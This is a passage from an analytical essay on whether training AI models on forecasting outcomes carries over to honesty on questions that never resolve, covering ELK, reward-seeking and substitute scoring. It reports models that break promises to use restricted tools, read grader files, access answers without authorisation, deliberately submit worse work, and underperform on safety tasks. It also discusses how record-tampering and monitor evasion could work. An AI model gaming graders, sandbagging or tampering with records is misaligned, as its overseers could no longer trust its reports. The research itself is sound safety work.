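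The forecasting company FutureSearch proposes a narrower approach in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It thinks its system can give causal forecasts when one person makes the decision, the system has the full context, and the decision comes soon and is hard to reverse. These conditions remove much of the confounding in the election example. If the system has all the information the decision maker has, the decision reveals little new about the state of the world. But few government policies have a single decision maker who can share all the relevant facts.

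Even ordinary conditional questions have to be asked in large numbers, because a forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a one-in-five chance, collecting 320 scored forecasts takes about 1,600 questions. Questions about policies that governments are unlikely to adopt would have to be far more numerous.

### Replaying the same world

Nobody can rerun an election, so the Forecasting Research Institute used a computer game called Freeciv. It is a free strategy game, modelled on *Civilization*, in which countries compete for territory, money and technology. An experimenter can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on to see what happens.

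In June 2026 the institute released a first version of this test, which Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) describe in *ForecastBench-Sim*. Forecasters read a report on a game as it stood after 60 turns, then answer questions about its state between turns 90 and 270. One question is how many cities a country called Komi will have at turn 240. The test distinguishes three quantities:

- P(Y), the chance that Y happens
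- P(Y | X), the chance that Y happens in games where X happens naturally
- P(Y | do(X)), the chance that Y happens if the experimenter makes X happen

In the election example, 53% is P(Y | X) and 45% is P(Y | do(X)). Real-world benchmarks can seldom score forecasts of P(Y | do(X)), but here an experimenter can change the saved game and watch the result.

So far the experimenters have tried two changes, switching a country's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. When told about the change, each of nine models gave forecasts that were on average closer to the outcome in the changed game than its original forecasts. The average improvement ranged across models from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

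Lee, Merrill and Karger also checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was just reacting to the word "if". With a condition that changed nothing, its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it got with no condition. With the real change of government, the score worsened to 0.360. They conclude that the model was responding to the condition's content. But 0.360 is much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The change may have made the game harder to predict, so that being told about it helped the model but left it far too confident. Lee, Merrill and Karger call these results demonstrations, and the release does not yet include the P(Y | X) questions needed to compare all three kinds.

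Another weakness is that the benchmark scores each forecast against one continuation of the game, so luck can look like an effect of the change. Lee, Merrill and Karger propose replaying the same start many times with different random numbers, which would allow each forecast to be scored against something close to the true probability of the outcome.

The ordinary forecasts in this test provide more evidence about transfer across time. The nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at 210 turns. At those two longer distances, they would have scored better by answering 50% every time. A separate analysis of numerical questions found the same overconfidence. When a model named a figure that it thought a country's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, the treasury was below that figure about half the time at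 the two longest horizons. The models could read the reports, since they made almost no mistakes on questions about the current turn, but their calibration got much worse on questions about turns further ahead.

Across 30 models, those that did well on Freeciv questions also tended to do well on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The rank correlation was 0.63 for questions 30 turns ahead and 0.43 over all horizons, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Freeciv scores correlated about as strongly (0.48) with a general index of AI capability, so the link may reflect general capability rather than skill that transfers between the game and the real world. The game's rule-based opponents also don't adapt as people do, so a model that predicts them well might still do badly at predicting human rivals.

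### Short-run records and beliefs about 2100

The best evidence on whether accuracy carries over to questions about the distant future comes from people. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with superforecasters and experts on possible threats to humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. After 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risks by 2100. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters did not lean towards high or low estimates of long-term risk.

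This shows that track records do not yet favour either side of the debate. It is weaker evidence that accuracy fails to carry over, because nobody knows which beliefs about 2100 are accurate. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%, the most accurate forecasters all say 5%, and half of the least accurate say 1% while the other half say 9%. Short-run accuracy would then have no correlation with the estimates, even though it had carried over perfectly. Thirty-eight questions are also too few to rank people reliably, especially since the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

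The tournament also showed how a method that does well on short-run questions can be wrong for long-run ones. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow trends. The same rule would predict poorly over a century in which large changes are likely. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, so a good general record did not guarantee accuracy on that subject.

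Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but were no better at predicting changes to national borders, even at short range. Accuracy fell faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons. This gives some reason to hope that short-range skill can extend to longer forecasts, but only in some subjects.

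*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because nobody can directly measure their calibration on the arrival of human-level AI. It calls extending such records to long-range questions an open problem. Near-term outcomes may not change people's minds much, either. In another project by the Forecasting Research Institute, people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring their views together. One of the best was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap in their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The institute also interviewed experts about which early events would matter most, and produced questions that eight superforecasters rated, on average, nine times as informative about AI extinction risk as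 popular questions on forecasting platforms. These questions make better use of short-range outcomes, but the approach relies on the superforecasters' judgement of how the near and distant events are connected.

### Able models, uneven judgement

A very capable model can lack good judgement on questions that are hard to grade. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

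Most of the other models' scores were indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the best of 19 models could reach 60% partly by luck. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Some mistakes had superficial causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt that inspired it.

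These labels reflect researchers' preferences, not how the projects turned out. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A model that could predict which projects would succeed might still score badly if researchers shared a mistaken view of what makes a good proposal. The test can show that models' judgements differ from experts', but not which are right.

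*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) graded research judgement by results. In eight machine-learning tasks, the model being tested chose experiments and drew conclusions, while another AI system wrote the code. The paper compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The tasks were deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback.

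So models can surpass experts at choosing experiments when scored against actual results, but they barely agree with experts when scored against expert preferences about safety proposals. One explanation is that the judgement models learned on checkable work has not carried over to other work. Another is that expert preferences are a poor measure of good research. The two tests also differ in subject, and only *TasteVal* let models learn from one experiment before choosing the next. For a direct comparison, researchers could have models judge pairs of safety proposals, then carry out both projects in each pair and see which ones produced useful results. Anthropic has automated safety research on problems where a benchmark can show whether a proposed fix works, partly because human judges would miss more errors on tasks without a benchmark.

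Neither *TASTE* nor *TasteVal* tested whether training on forecasts helps, so their results aren't direct evidence for or against transfer from forecasting. They do suggest that developers shouldn't expect good judgement on hard-to-check work to appear by itself as models improve. Restraint may also fail to carry over from forecasts to ordinary conversation. A model might put a claim at 10% when asked for a probability but otherwise state it as fact, and forecasting scores wouldn't measure this.

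### Holding back a whole subject

A better experiment would train a model on outcomes in some subjects and test it in a very different one, keeping the test answers from everyone involved in the training. Developers could train on elections, markets and sport, for example, but not medicine. An independent group would keep the medical questions secret. Some could be about drug trials whose results the companies know but have not published. Others could be about disputed causes of disease that research settled after the model's knowledge cutoff.

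The experiment would compare four copies of the same model. One would get no extra training, and another would train on outcomes in the other subjects. A third would answer the same training questions but get its rewards from human ratings, to show whether the model learns anything from outcomes that it would not learn from ratings. A fourth would train on outcomes in medicine, using questions that are not in the test, to show how much improvement is possible.

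Suppose the untrained copy gets a Brier score of 0.22 on the sealed questions and the copy trained on medicine gets 0.18. If the copy trained on other subjects gets 0.20, half of the possible gain has carried over. Burns and colleagues used a similar measure for weak-to-strong supervision. To check whether a copy improved only by lowering its confidence, an analyst could recalibrate every copy on half of the questions and compare their scores on the other half. A copy that had improved only in this way would then lose its advantage.

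By the earlier calculation, the test would need about 660 independent questions to reliably detect a 10-point error, and few companies have that many unpublished trials. Experimenters could add other results that exist but are not yet public, such as those from attempts to repeat psychology experiments. They could also repeat the test in several subject areas at different distances from the training questions. If half of the gain carried over to medicine but almost none to psychology, a good average score would hide that decline.

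Before the answers came out, doctors could say how much they would rely on each copy. That would test whether a forecasting record leads people to trust the right system on questions they can't check. The sealed set could include questions about the cause of a disease, but not questions about how to weigh a cure against prevention, because nobody has the answers to those.

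## Could a model forecast well and still mislead where no outcome will come?

A good forecasting record shows that a model gives accurate probabilities when somebody will check them. The model could get that record by always reporting its beliefs, or by following any other policy that gives the same answers to checkable questions. Alignment researchers study this difficulty as "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its questioners cannot observe.

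### The guarded diamond

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, posed the problem in 2021 with a story about a vault. An AI system runs the vault's locks and machinery to protect a diamond, while the owners watch through a camera. The system has learned to predict what the camera will show, and in doing so has presumably learned a lot about what happens in the vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the system may have internal information that the diamond is gone, but the owners will see nothing wrong.

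The owners therefore want a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. A "translator", which puts the system's beliefs into plain language, would answer all of these cases correctly. So would a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the camera would conclude and reports that. The two disagree only when the camera fools the owners: the translator says the diamond is gone, and the human simulator says it is there. Adding such cases to the training would favour the human simulator, because the owners would label them wrongly. A second camera would help only until a thief found a way to fool both.

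### What outcomes rule out

The proposal's advantage over training on approval is that forecasts are eventually checked against outcomes. Suppose a model thinks that an Alzheimer's drug has a 20% chance of succeeding in its trial, and knows that most experts would say 50%. Repeating the experts' figure worsens its expected Brier score by 0.3², or 0.09. By the method used earlier, about 56 independent questions like this one give an 80% chance of exposing a habit of repeating experts' figures. Human raters who agree with the experts would never expose it, however many answers they read.

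The gain is largest when the model can forecast much better than the people it might imitate. If its own estimate were 45%, exposing the imitation would take about 3,100 questions. The best systems only tie with superforecasters, so there may still be few questions on which imitating the best people would make their forecasts much less accurate.

Even with unlimited questions, outcomes cannot distinguish a model that reports what is true from one that reports what somebody will record. Suppose 10% of drug trials conceal a serious side effect and investigators uncover one case in five. Both models should give a 2% probability that investigators will find concealment in a particular trial. The first model gives a 10% probability that there was any concealment, while the second still gives 2%. Only the question about the investigators ever resolves, and both models give the right probability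 for it.

Outcomes also cannot distinguish a model that is always honest from one that is honest only when it expects a grade. The table compares four policies that one model could follow with the same beliefs. As before, the model gives the drug a 20% chance of succeeding in the trial, while experts say 50%. It also thinks there is a 30% chance that the protein the drug removes is a main cause of the disease, while experts say 70%. Officials will record the trial result correctly. No outcome will settle the question about the cause, but the model thinks there is an 80% chance that a committee forced to write down an answer would choose "yes". The last column shows the Brier score the model would expect on the cause question if somebody could look up the truth, with lower scores being better.

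| Policy | Answer on the trial | Expected score | Answer on the cause | Expected score if someone knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report its own belief | 20% | 0.16 | 30% | 0.21 |
| Report what experts would say | 50% | 0.25 | 70% | 0.37 |
| Report what the record would show | 20% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.46 |
| Report its own belief only when it expects a grade | 20% | 0.16 | Anything | 0.21 to 0.70 |

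Scoring forecasts against outcomes identifies the model that echoes experts. The other three policies get the same score on every trial, and no outsider can calculate the last column because it depends on the model's private beliefs. Under the last policy, the model's answer about the cause could be anything, because the score never depended on it. The answer might happen to be honest, or it might flatter the person asking or serve some other aim.

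### A proof, and what it assumes

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) states this problem mathematically. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables joined by arrows. Some variables describe the world, some are an agent's decisions, and one is the "utility" that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides. A variable is latent for anyone who cannot observe it directly. In the paper's main example, an AI system reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and people ask it whether the sun was shining. The system may be able to infer the answer, because sunshine affects the measurements. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so their reward cannot depend directly on it.

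As before, a truthful answer matches the world, while an honest answer gives the single value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. An agent is "robustly capable" if it acts optimally no matter how the probabilities in its environment change. For example, it stops relying on a wind gauge that has jammed.

Their positive result concerns questions that the agent's observations are enough to settle. They prove that above some level of capability, an agent's best guesses on these questions are always correct, so the honest policies and the truthful policies are the same. Rewarding truth also encourages honesty more widely. They give the example of a football referee rewarded for each call that an infallible video review confirms. The referee does best by always making the call that seems most likely to be right, even though some of those calls will be wrong. Outcomes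 check forecasts in the same way that the video review checks the referee's calls.

The negative results concern an evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would give. This could happen in forecasting, because the automatic resolver described earlier made a predictable mistake by treating a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened.

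The impossibility theorem covers the better case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Honesty and evaluation simulation then earn identical rewards on every training question, so a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either one. Evaluators could make such mistakes on unresolvable questions, because only people or other models can evaluate the answers, and both can be wrong.

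The word "indifferent" matters here because the theorem doesn't cover how likely each result is, and real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied over 100 training sequences, tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and points to salient features as a driver of their behaviour there. If developers understood such tendencies well enough, they might design training that favours honesty. The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that inspect the agent's internal workings.

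Friedl and colleagues make some assumptions that favor the developers. For example, they assume that the agent and the people questioning it divide the world into the same variables, so nobody has to explain a concept that people lack. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward, which is false of a forecast that investors read. Their agents name a single most likely value, while forecasters give probabilities, but the central argument doesn't seem to depend on this difference. Wherever the record is accurate, the probability that a claim is true equals the probability that the record will show it as true.

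This is also why the earlier proof about scoring rules cannot settle the question. Friedl and colleagues point out that researchers who study proper scoring start with a forecaster who already wants a good score and find the reward that makes honesty its best choice. The aim of ELK is to shape what the system wants, so that people can ask it a question and get an honest answer with no reward at stake.

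### Evidence that training can teach models to aim at the grader

A reward-seeker is a model that works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. It doesn't have to cheat. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig the tests on its code but refrains because it expects graders to notice. The model behaves as its designers intended, but it would lose that reason to do so if nobody graded it. A reward-seeking forecaster could likewise give an honest answer to every question that somebody will score.

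A reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it was trained to believe the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference above the other party's. Changing only the belief about the grader would have given ambiguous results, because a model might assume that users share the grader's preference.

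They applied this test to several stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more at later stages. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete the task without the tool. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but only 9% of the time after reading documents with those preferences reversed. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*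 (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, reports a similar pattern in a test where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

The late version is therefore close to the last policy in the table. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader wanted honesty. An observer who saw only the 9% figure would have thought it trustworthy.

The method passed some checks. When the researchers trained models to please a known party, the largest gap on short Python tasks was for that party each time. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests sided with the grader by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding. The effect may also depend on the model or the training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*,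 vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The available evidence shows that training can produce reward-seeking, but not how often.

Coding may encourage reward-seeking more than forecasting does, because a program can pass its tests without working, while it is hard to score well on election questions without knowing something about elections. But forecasting still rewards some attention to the grader. A careful forecaster reads the resolution rules, checks which source will decide the question, and considers how that source might be late or wrong. These skills are useful, but they also give a model practice at predicting what the source will report instead of what will happen.

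### Does a varied diet of questions help?

Training on varied questions makes the outcomes less correlated and may help good judgement carry over, but it may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

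Varied training may favor reward-seeking reasoning because such reasoning applies to every subject. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training questions spread evenly over 100 subjects. A rule of thumb about drug trials can be rewarded on only 10 of them, while the habit of asking "what will the grader count as right?" can be rewarded on all 1,000. If every question were about drug trials, the rule of thumb could be rewarded just as often. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, varied enough training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

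But "work out what is true and say it" is also a general strategy, and it would earn credit on all 1,000 questions. Varied questions should therefore weaken narrow tricks, but they don't obviously favor reward-seeking over honesty where outcomes are recorded accurately. Reward-seeking could gain an advantage if developers mix forecasting with tasks whose graders are easier to fool. A model that learns to study the grader on those tasks may keep doing so when it forecasts, and training on forecast outcomes would do little to stop it.

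Training can also spread habits that are not themselves rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to how closely it is associated with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If a model's better forecasts happen to come with more confident explanations, training on the forecasts would make the confident style more common, even though the Brier score does not measure explanations. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the changes in models trained with GRPO, the method described earlier. Such a habit could do real harm on the cause question, where a reader has only the explanation to judge by.

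Models can also hold back without saying so. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done this on some safety research tasks, where its work was worse than on comparable tasks with a different purpose.

### Hiding which questions count

One remedy is to mix questions so that a model cannot predict which ones the developers will grade. A model whose only goal is a good grade would then answer every question as if it will be graded, for the same reason that the counterfactual oracle described earlier answers as if nobody will read its forecast. But the incentive is weak. Misreporting by 40 percentage points worsens the model's score by an average of 0.16 on a question that is certain to be graded, but by only 0.0016 if the model puts the chance of grading at 1%. A model with some other reason to mislead might accept that penalty.

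The model must also expect to be graded on accuracy rather than approval. Suppose its own estimate on the cause question is 30%, and it expects an equal chance of being checked against the truth or rated by a person who believes 70%. If the rating falls with the squared distance from 70%, the model's best answer is 50%, which neither it nor the rater believes. Developers who train one model on both outcomes and approval could create this incentive by accident.

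Disguising the questions is harder still. Forecasting questions have dates and resolution rules, and "How should a health service weigh a cure against prevention?" has neither. Adding a rule, such as "resolves according to an expert panel in 2030", would encourage the model to predict what the panel will say. Capable models are also good at noticing when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues report that gpt-5.5 recognised a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and for that reason wrote in the style the user preferred.

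A better version would disguise some checkable questions as uncheckable ones. Developers could ask about recently settled causes of disease, like those in the sealed test proposed earlier, in the same words they use for open disputes, and score the answers. A model that is honest only when it expects to be scored would then have to be honest about many causal questions. The method would not work for moral questions, because developers have no verified answers to score against.

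### Looking inside the model

The impossibility theorem does not rule out methods that read a model's internal activity directly. Researchers often use a probe, a simple statistical tool trained to detect particular information in that activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of this general kind detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 distinguished between environments that were easier and harder to exploit. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, which is evidence that the representation was affecting what it did.

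Detecting that a model is thinking about a grader is easier than finding out what it believes about Alzheimer's disease. A researcher who trains a probe for belief needs examples with known answers, and on most of those the experts are right. The probe could therefore learn to detect what experts think instead of what the model believes, which is the human simulator problem again. To reduce this risk, researchers could take resolved forecasts on which the model disagreed with the experts and was consistently closer to the truth, and keep only probes that agreed with the model's forecasts. This would rule out many probes that misread beliefs, but it would not prove that the remaining ones read them correctly on questions without outcomes.

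Developers would have to be careful about using such a probe in the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating the monitor had missed, although they tested only small models and simple monitors. A more cautious approach is to use the probe only to check the finished model.

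### Guarding the record of outcomes

A model that aims to match the record can also improve its score by changing the record. If it gave an event a 90% chance and the event did not happen, its Brier score is 0.81. Getting the resolver to record that the event happened would lower the score to 0.01, the same as if it had forecast 10% with an accurate record.

Models already interfere with grading in other settings. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 looked for or read the grader's files in up to a third of runs on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A forecasting system that behaved similarly might read a stored answer, edit a web page that the resolver consults, or publish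 an article for the resolver to find.

Most of the precautions are ordinary record-keeping. The developers fix the rules and sources before they ask the question, and lock each forecast as soon as the model gives it. The forecasting model cannot write to the record or to any source that feeds it. A separate system finds the outcome without seeing the forecasts, and people recheck a random sample of the records. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one false record, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The checkers need sources that the model could not have altered, or they will confirm the false entries.

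Such precautions make the record match the truth more often on resolvable questions, but they do nothing to make a model honest when it detects that there will be no record.

### Is honesty the simpler habit?

Defenders of the proposal can reply that honesty is probably the easiest of these policies to learn. Any model that forecasts the drug trial well has to form an accurate estimate, and an honest model reports that estimate. A model that is honest only when it expects a grade must also predict whether its answer will be graded and have another way of answering when it won't be. If training tends to find the simplest policy that earns the reward, an honest forecaster should remain honest on questions about causes and values. The impossibility theorem doesn't contradict this, because it applies to training without that tendency.

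The argument that honesty is simpler works best against elaborate deception, where a model keeps one set of answers for graders and another for everyone else. It is weaker against a model that only tries to get a good grade, because that aim is also simple, applies to every task, and needs no separate plan for deceiving anyone. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that wanting reward is only one of several related motivations, and that some of the others are at least as plausible. For the argument to hold, honesty would have to be simpler than all of these motivations.

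Honesty may also be more complicated on the questions that matter most. On the trial question, the model's estimate and the answer are both a probability of the same event. On the cause question, the model may represent the disease in terms that no doctor uses, so it would have to translate them to answer honestly. It could skip that translation by predicting what a doctor would say, which is the kind of prediction language models are extensively trained to make on human text. Forecasting training discourages predicting what people would say only on questions whose outcomes become known.

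Experimenters could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to test whether a forecasting model trained on outcomes has learned to answer honestly or to seek reward. They would use fake documents to teach one copy of the model that graders of questions about disease reward agreement with official guidelines, and another copy that they reward disagreement. Both sets of documents would contain the same medical facts. The two copies should give nearly the same answers about the cause of Alzheimer's if the model is honest, but different answers if it seeks reward.

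## Can answers be scored when the outcome is distant or never arrives?

When an outcome is far off or will never come, developers can still score an answer against a substitute. Researchers have proposed four main ones: the model's own later forecast, the verdict of a careful investigation, the model's answers to related questions, and other forecasters' answers. Each rewards accuracy or honesty under certain conditions, but with any of them a model can still score well while being wrong.

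### Forecasting the next forecast

A model that developers always reward within a month of its answer may never learn to use its full ability on questions that take longer to resolve. *Recursive forecasting*, Arun's 2026 proposal from Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical system whose forecasts are excellent up to a month ahead. In August 2032, people ask it about November's presidential election, and it gives a polished argument that later events contradict. The system could have forecast the election well, but during training a reward model had graded its long-range answers immediately, before anyone could check them, so it learned to make them impressive rather than accurate.

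Arun's remedy divides the wait into steps of one month:

1. On 7 August, the model forecasts what it will say on 7 September.
2. On 7 September, it forecasts what it will say on 7 October. Developers use this answer to score the one from August.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts who will win. This answer scores the one from September.
4. On 7 November, the election result scores the answer from October.

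Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning in August, and new polls will move this to either 50% or 70% by September, with equal probability. The August forecast with the best expected Brier score against the September forecast is the average of the two, 60%. More generally, a forecaster who expects to change their mind in a particular direction should do so now, so their current belief is their best forecast of their future honest forecast. The same reasoning applies at every step up to the November result, so that result gives the model a reason to be accurate in August, even though the August reward arrives within a month.

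Scoring against the next forecast also reduces the effect of luck. By the method used earlier, it would take about 370 election results, but only about 15 of the next month's forecasts, to show that a forecaster who says 50% on questions like this one is worse than one who says 60%. This is useful only if those later forecasts are accurate.

Reinforcement learning has long used the same idea under the name of temporal difference learning. A program estimates the value of its situation, moves to a new situation, estimates again, and adjusts the first estimate towards the second:

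V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimate in August and V(s′) is the estimate in September. The reward r received between them is zero because the election has not happened yet. The discount γ is 1 because a win in November counts in full, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If the August estimate is 60%, the September estimate is 70% and α is 0.1, the program raises its estimate for situations like August's to 61%.

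The two methods differ mainly in purpose. Temporal difference learning makes a program better at estimating, while recursive forecasting is meant to give an already capable model a reason to report its best estimate. Recursive forecasting might therefore work before any training, if the model believes the developers will score it as they promised. Arun thinks this need for trust could be a serious problem for developers who have no record of keeping their commitments to AI systems.

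### How a small bias adds up

A model may also have a slight preference for optimistic answers. Suppose that this preference works like a bonus of b times the probability it reports, and that it expects its next forecast to average m. It then picks the report r that maximises

−(r − m)² + br

The best choice is r = m + b/2. If the model predicts that its later answers will contain the same bias, every step adds another b/2.

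With b at 0.04, each step adds two percentage points. If the candidate's true chance is 50%, the model forecasts 52% in October, 54% in September and 56% in August. If developers used 13 weekly steps instead, the August forecast would be 76%. A direct three-month forecast scored against the result would be wrong by only two points. Shorter steps bring faster rewards but add the bias more times. Arun notes that under the logarithmic score the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a bonus that raises a 1% forecast to 1.1% in one step would more than triple it over 13 steps.

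Training should reduce this kind of bias, because each step produces an error that developers can observe. If the model says 56% in August and 54% in September, its August answer loses reward. But if the model is bad at judging elections, the error enters once, in October, and passes back to August unchanged. The September and August scores will look fine, and developers can detect the error only from the election results.

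The chain can score answers about distant events, but it fails completely if no result ever comes. A model that answers 60% every month predicts its own next answer perfectly, and so does one that always answers 10% or 99%. In the election case, the November result gives a bad constant answer a poor score. The question of what causes Alzheimer's disease has no such check unless research settles it by some known date.

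The method also requires people to control the rewards when the outcome arrives. Arun warns against using it to ask whether AI systems will seize power, because the last forecaster in the chain might expect those systems to do the grading. As with any forecast, self-fulfilling predictions and tampering with outcomes remain possible. It suits a model that seeks reward soon, but would not help with one that mainly seeks to please the person asking.

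Arun presents an argument rather than an experiment. Developers could run a first test fairly easily by collecting direct and recursive forecasts on questions that resolve in three months and comparing their accuracy.

### Forecasting the verdict of an investigation

Some questions could be answered with enough work, but investigating all of them would be too expensive. Developers can have the model answer every question, then investigate a few chosen at random and score only those answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check, gives the example of asking whether ten published studies would replicate. Honest answers remain the best strategy as long as researchers might repeat any of the ten, because the chance that a study is repeated scales the expected score of every possible answer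 equally and doesn't change which answer is best.

Rare checks make the incentive weak, as the earlier example of a 1% chance of grading showed, but developers can compensate with larger rewards. If they investigate 10 of 200 questions, they can multiply the rewards by 20. The average incentive is then the same as if they had investigated all 200, although the total reward depends more on chance.

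Repeating a study produces a real outcome, but many investigations end only in somebody's judgement. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a 2019 experiment that tested whether forecasters could predict such a judgement. The judge, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, was an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution, such as that Britain's laws favoured industry more than those of continental Europe, and spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each claim after about 45 minutes of research. They did not know which claims she would investigate. The organisers chose eight at random, and she spent six hours on them.

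The forecasters' combined predictions had an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, which the organisers compare to giving a 70% probability to an event that then happens. The judge's own initial estimates scored about −4, comparable to giving such an event 5%. A separate group of online crowdworkers also scored about −4, but they had less time and did not know who the judge was.

Getting a combined prediction from the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim, so a smaller group might have been nearly as good for much less money. The improvement may also be weak evidence of historical insight, because the organisers suspect that much of it came from adding uncertainty to initial estimates that were too narrow.

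This test used ten claims from one book and a single judge, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how well. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters may have influenced the judgements they were predicting, even though the organisers had removed the forecasters' probabilities and opinions. She researched two of the claims for three more hours each, and reread her notes on the others a week later. Her conclusions hardly changed, so the forecasters had a stable target, but this doesn't show that she was right.

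As in the earlier committee example, a model trained this way has an incentive to predict the judge's mistakes. If it predicts that a panel of doctors will blame a protein for Alzheimer's disease, it scores best by giving the same answer, even if its own estimate differs. Choosing the scored questions at random prevents the model from saving its effort for those questions, but it doesn't correct the panel's bias. More thorough investigations help only if they bring the panel closer to the truth.

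### Leaving the judgement to a better AI

Developers could also store today's answers and have a more capable AI system judge them in, say, 2030. That system could read every relevant study and repeat the statistical analyses. It might also be cheap enough to judge every answer rather than a random few. If the present model predicted that its judge would be well informed, tailoring its answers to current opinion would be a poor strategy.

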